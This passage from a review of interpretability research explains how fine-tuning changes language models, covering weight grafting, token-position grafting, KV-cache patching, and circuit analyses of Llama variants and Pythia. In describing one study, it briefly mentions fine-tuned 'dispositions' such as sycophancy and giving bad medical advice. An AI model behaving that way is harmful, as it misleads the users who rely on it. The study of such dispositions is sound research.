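*TuCo* (2025) avoids the problem in a similar way. It gives the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each layer the same input and takes the difference between their outputs, which isolates that layer's own change.

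Weight grafting has its own weakness, because a grafted component may receive input from pretrained components instead of the fine-tuned ones it normally works with. If it then fails, this mismatch may be the cause.

### Switching weights at chosen tokens

Dynamic weight grafting combines the two approaches. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, a paper later retitled *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, choose fine-tuned or pretrained weights separately for each component $c$ and token position $t$:

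$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1\\ \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0\end{cases}$$

The model processes a sentence as follows:

1. At each token, load the fine-tuned weights for the components that the mask selects there.
2. Process the token and save the keys and values that later tokens will use for attention.
3. Restore the pretrained weights and move to the next token.

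The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 sets of invented film facts, which the pretrained models could not have known. Each set appeared in up to ten wordings, some as articles and some as questions and answers. In a typical test, the model had to complete "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" with the name of the invented co-star.

Using all the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered all or nearly all of the fine-tuned performance in every model. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave accuracy near zero, as in the pretrained model.

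The model can produce the fact by two routes. In the "enrichment" route, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star while processing the actor's name, and pretrained weights can then extract it at the end. In the "recall" route, pretrained weights process the name, and the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token. Either route can work alone for some facts. Recall alone scored 53% in Gemma, where the fine-tuned model scored 100%, and enrichment alone scored 28% in GPT-2 XL.

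These percentages come from a lenient measure that counts an answer as correct if the right token is among the model's five most likely tokens. In one Gemma example that used only the enrichment route, the model assigned a probability of 36.5% to "a" and 1.6% to the correct answer, "Robert", and this counted as correct. Each route alone did worse under stricter measures and after gentler fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing features from two models sometimes makes the model predict common words instead, which would be consistent with the mismatch problem.

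In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, using fine-tuned weights at every position except the actor's name worked much better than using them only at the last token, so the words between the name and the last token must also contribute.

To see which components recall the fact, the researchers used the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A starred with B" often fails to learn that B starred with A. They trained one model on facts in a single direction, so that it learned the format but not the reversed answers, and a second model on both directions. They then copied components from the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, copying the attention output matrices and feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance.

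The other attention matrices mattered little once both models had learned the format. When the researchers started from the pretrained model instead, recall also needed attention weights trained on the format, both at the actor's name and at the last token. Geva and colleagues had earlier found that disabling attention did more damage than disabling feed-forward blocks. Nief and colleagues argue that their method gives a finer distinction because it doesn't destroy information.

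The main pattern also appeared in Gemma fine-tuned on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, though each route was weaker alone. But the experiments localize facts mainly to token positions. Because the experiments swap whole matrices or the whole network at those positions, they don't show that the facts fit into a sparse set of parameters.

Token positions matter for other kinds of fine-tuning too. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied saved keys and values between base models and LoRA fine-tuned versions with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Copying them for a whole prompt is equivalent to reading the prompt with one model's weights and writing the answer with the other's. Across twelve tasks, the results depended on what the model had learned:

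| Learned behaviour | Fine-tuned model reads, base model writes | Base model reads, fine-tuned model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions, such as always answering in German | Mostly present | Mostly absent |
| Dispositions, such as giving bad medical advice | Often present | Often absent |
| Capabilities, such as extracting structured records | Mostly absent | Mostly present |

For dispositions, the last prompt token mattered a great deal, and sycophancy usually also required copying the keys and values of the answer tokens. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can add a signal to the prompt's representations that activates behaviour the base model already has. Capabilities required the fine-tuned weights while the model generated its response. This difference between dispositions and capabilities is less clear after full fine-tuning or with higher learning rates, when the model relies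 less on its representations of the prompt.

### An existing circuit becomes stronger

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, searched for the circuit that Llama-7B uses to track which of seven boxes contains an object. Path patching produced 90 attention heads, and removing those that contributed less than 1% left 72. The researchers kept all the feed-forward blocks and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama:

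| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model's accuracy | 72-head circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0–1%, so the original circuit still matters after fine-tuning. But faithfulness, like recovery, includes what the model could do before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 points, and the original circuit accounts for only about 40% of that gain (7 points in Goat and 6 in FLoat). A new search in these two models found circuits of 175 heads that contained most of the original one.

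Some heads in the circuit detect the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and "value fetcher" heads use it to retrieve the object. To identify these roles, Prakash and colleagues trained masks over heads by gradient descent. They then patched in activations from a different list. When they patched the position heads, the model tended to name the object in the original list at the position taken from the other list, which suggests that these heads carry the object's position rather than its name. The roles stayed the same after fine-tuning.

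Pasting the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. These outputs had therefore improved, but the improvement could have come from earlier components, as in the toy model. Pasting in outputs from the heads that transmit positions also helped a lot, which makes an earlier source plausible. Grafting only the value fetchers' weights would show how much these heads themselves had improved.

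### A thin layer over an old skill

Synthetic tasks give more control over what a model knows before fine-tuning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

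When "b" had been rare in pretraining, the models tended to take this shortcut. Removing 5–15 neurons restored accurate counting of "a" and reduced accuracy on the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a small change a "wrapper" around the old skill. This is better evidence of localization than showing only that a graft is sufficient, because removing the neurons impairs the new behaviour and uncovers the old one.

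Fine-tuning did not always produce a wrapper. With a larger learning rate and no shortcut in the data, it changed the model's attention patterns. The shortcut also favored a wrapper more than most real tasks would, since few of them differ from an old task by only a constant.

A more realistic test used small models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. After the first fine-tuning, one model included twists in 12% of its stories, the same starting rate as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, it included them in 56%, compared with 31% for the control. The old ability had evidently survived, though the test doesn't show where in the model it is.

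### Do connections change more than components?

These studies mostly started from models that already had a relevant skill. Wang, Hu and colleagues instead chose five kinds of mathematical problem on which the pretrained models did badly, in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025). They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and used EAP-IG to extract a circuit at each checkpoint, keeping 5% of the connections. Relative to their numbers in the original circuit, connections changed two to three times as much as components. The changes shrank as training continued.

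Wang and colleagues contrast this reorganization with the finding that fine-tuning mainly adds components to an existing circuit. But the difference depends partly on whether one counts components or connections. A component can stay in the circuit while its connections change, so connections will usually look less stable.

The toy model shows how little needs to change. Suppose the finder always output ±1, and fine-tuning only raised the fetcher's multiplier from 0.2 to 2:

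| Share of the finder's effect | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Through the fetcher | 29% | 80% |
| Directly to the score | 71% | 20% |

Both connections from the finder were there throughout, and only one weight changed. A search that keeps only the strongest connection would make it look as if one had disappeared and the other had emerged.

A circuit can also be faithful to a model that fails at the task, because it can reproduce the model's wrong answers. The circuits' faithfulness was already about 78% or higher before fine-tuning, but this does not show that they contained a method for solving the problems. The circuit changes were still useful in practice, since giving more LoRA capacity to the layers whose connections changed most raised performance by an average of 2.46% over standard LoRA.

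Other researchers have applied these methods to newer forms of training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses EAP-IG to study attention heads that emerge when models learn to reason. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) uses EAP because removing connections one at a time would take two forward passes per connection.

### Would a mask and a circuit agree?

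The most direct comparison would be to learn a weight mask and find a circuit for the same skill in the same fine-tuned model. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) comes close. It compares three ways of choosing which parameters to tune and measures how well the resulting circuits match those of a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks. Its own method, which tries to predict where fine-tuning will act, gave the closest match, while the other two performed about equally. This suggests that choosing parameters well can produce a circuit similar to the one from full fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't compare a circuit with a learned grafting region.

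Even perfect results from both methods might not overlap much. In the last toy example, the pretrained model answers "book" to both questions, and grafting the fetcher's multiplier alone fixes this, so the region contains one number. The circuit also includes the finder, which identifies the box the question is about, but the mask leaves the finder out because fine-tuning never changed it.

RoBERTa's grafts could work the same way. The QNLI graft might switch on a large pretrained circuit for comparing sentences that lies mostly outside the grafted region. The region's size would then show how little had to change, but not how complex the skill is. The wrapper experiments make this plausible, but they didn't examine grafts this sparse.

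A circuit may contain the finder and fetcher both before and after fine-tuning without showing that one stronger weight produced the new skill. It can also leave out components like the recency head, whose output is the same across the chosen inputs.

FLoat-7B would be a good model for testing both methods together, because training changed all its parameters and its entity-tracking circuit is known. Researchers could learn a mask that recovers the model's 16-point gain, then count how many of the selected attention parameters belong to the circuit's 175 heads. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads, so at most about 17% of a random selection would fall in the circuit. A much higher share would mean fine-tuning acted mainly on the circuit's heads. If the share were near 17%, the next step would be to patch the grafted model to see whether changes elsewhere make those heads work better.
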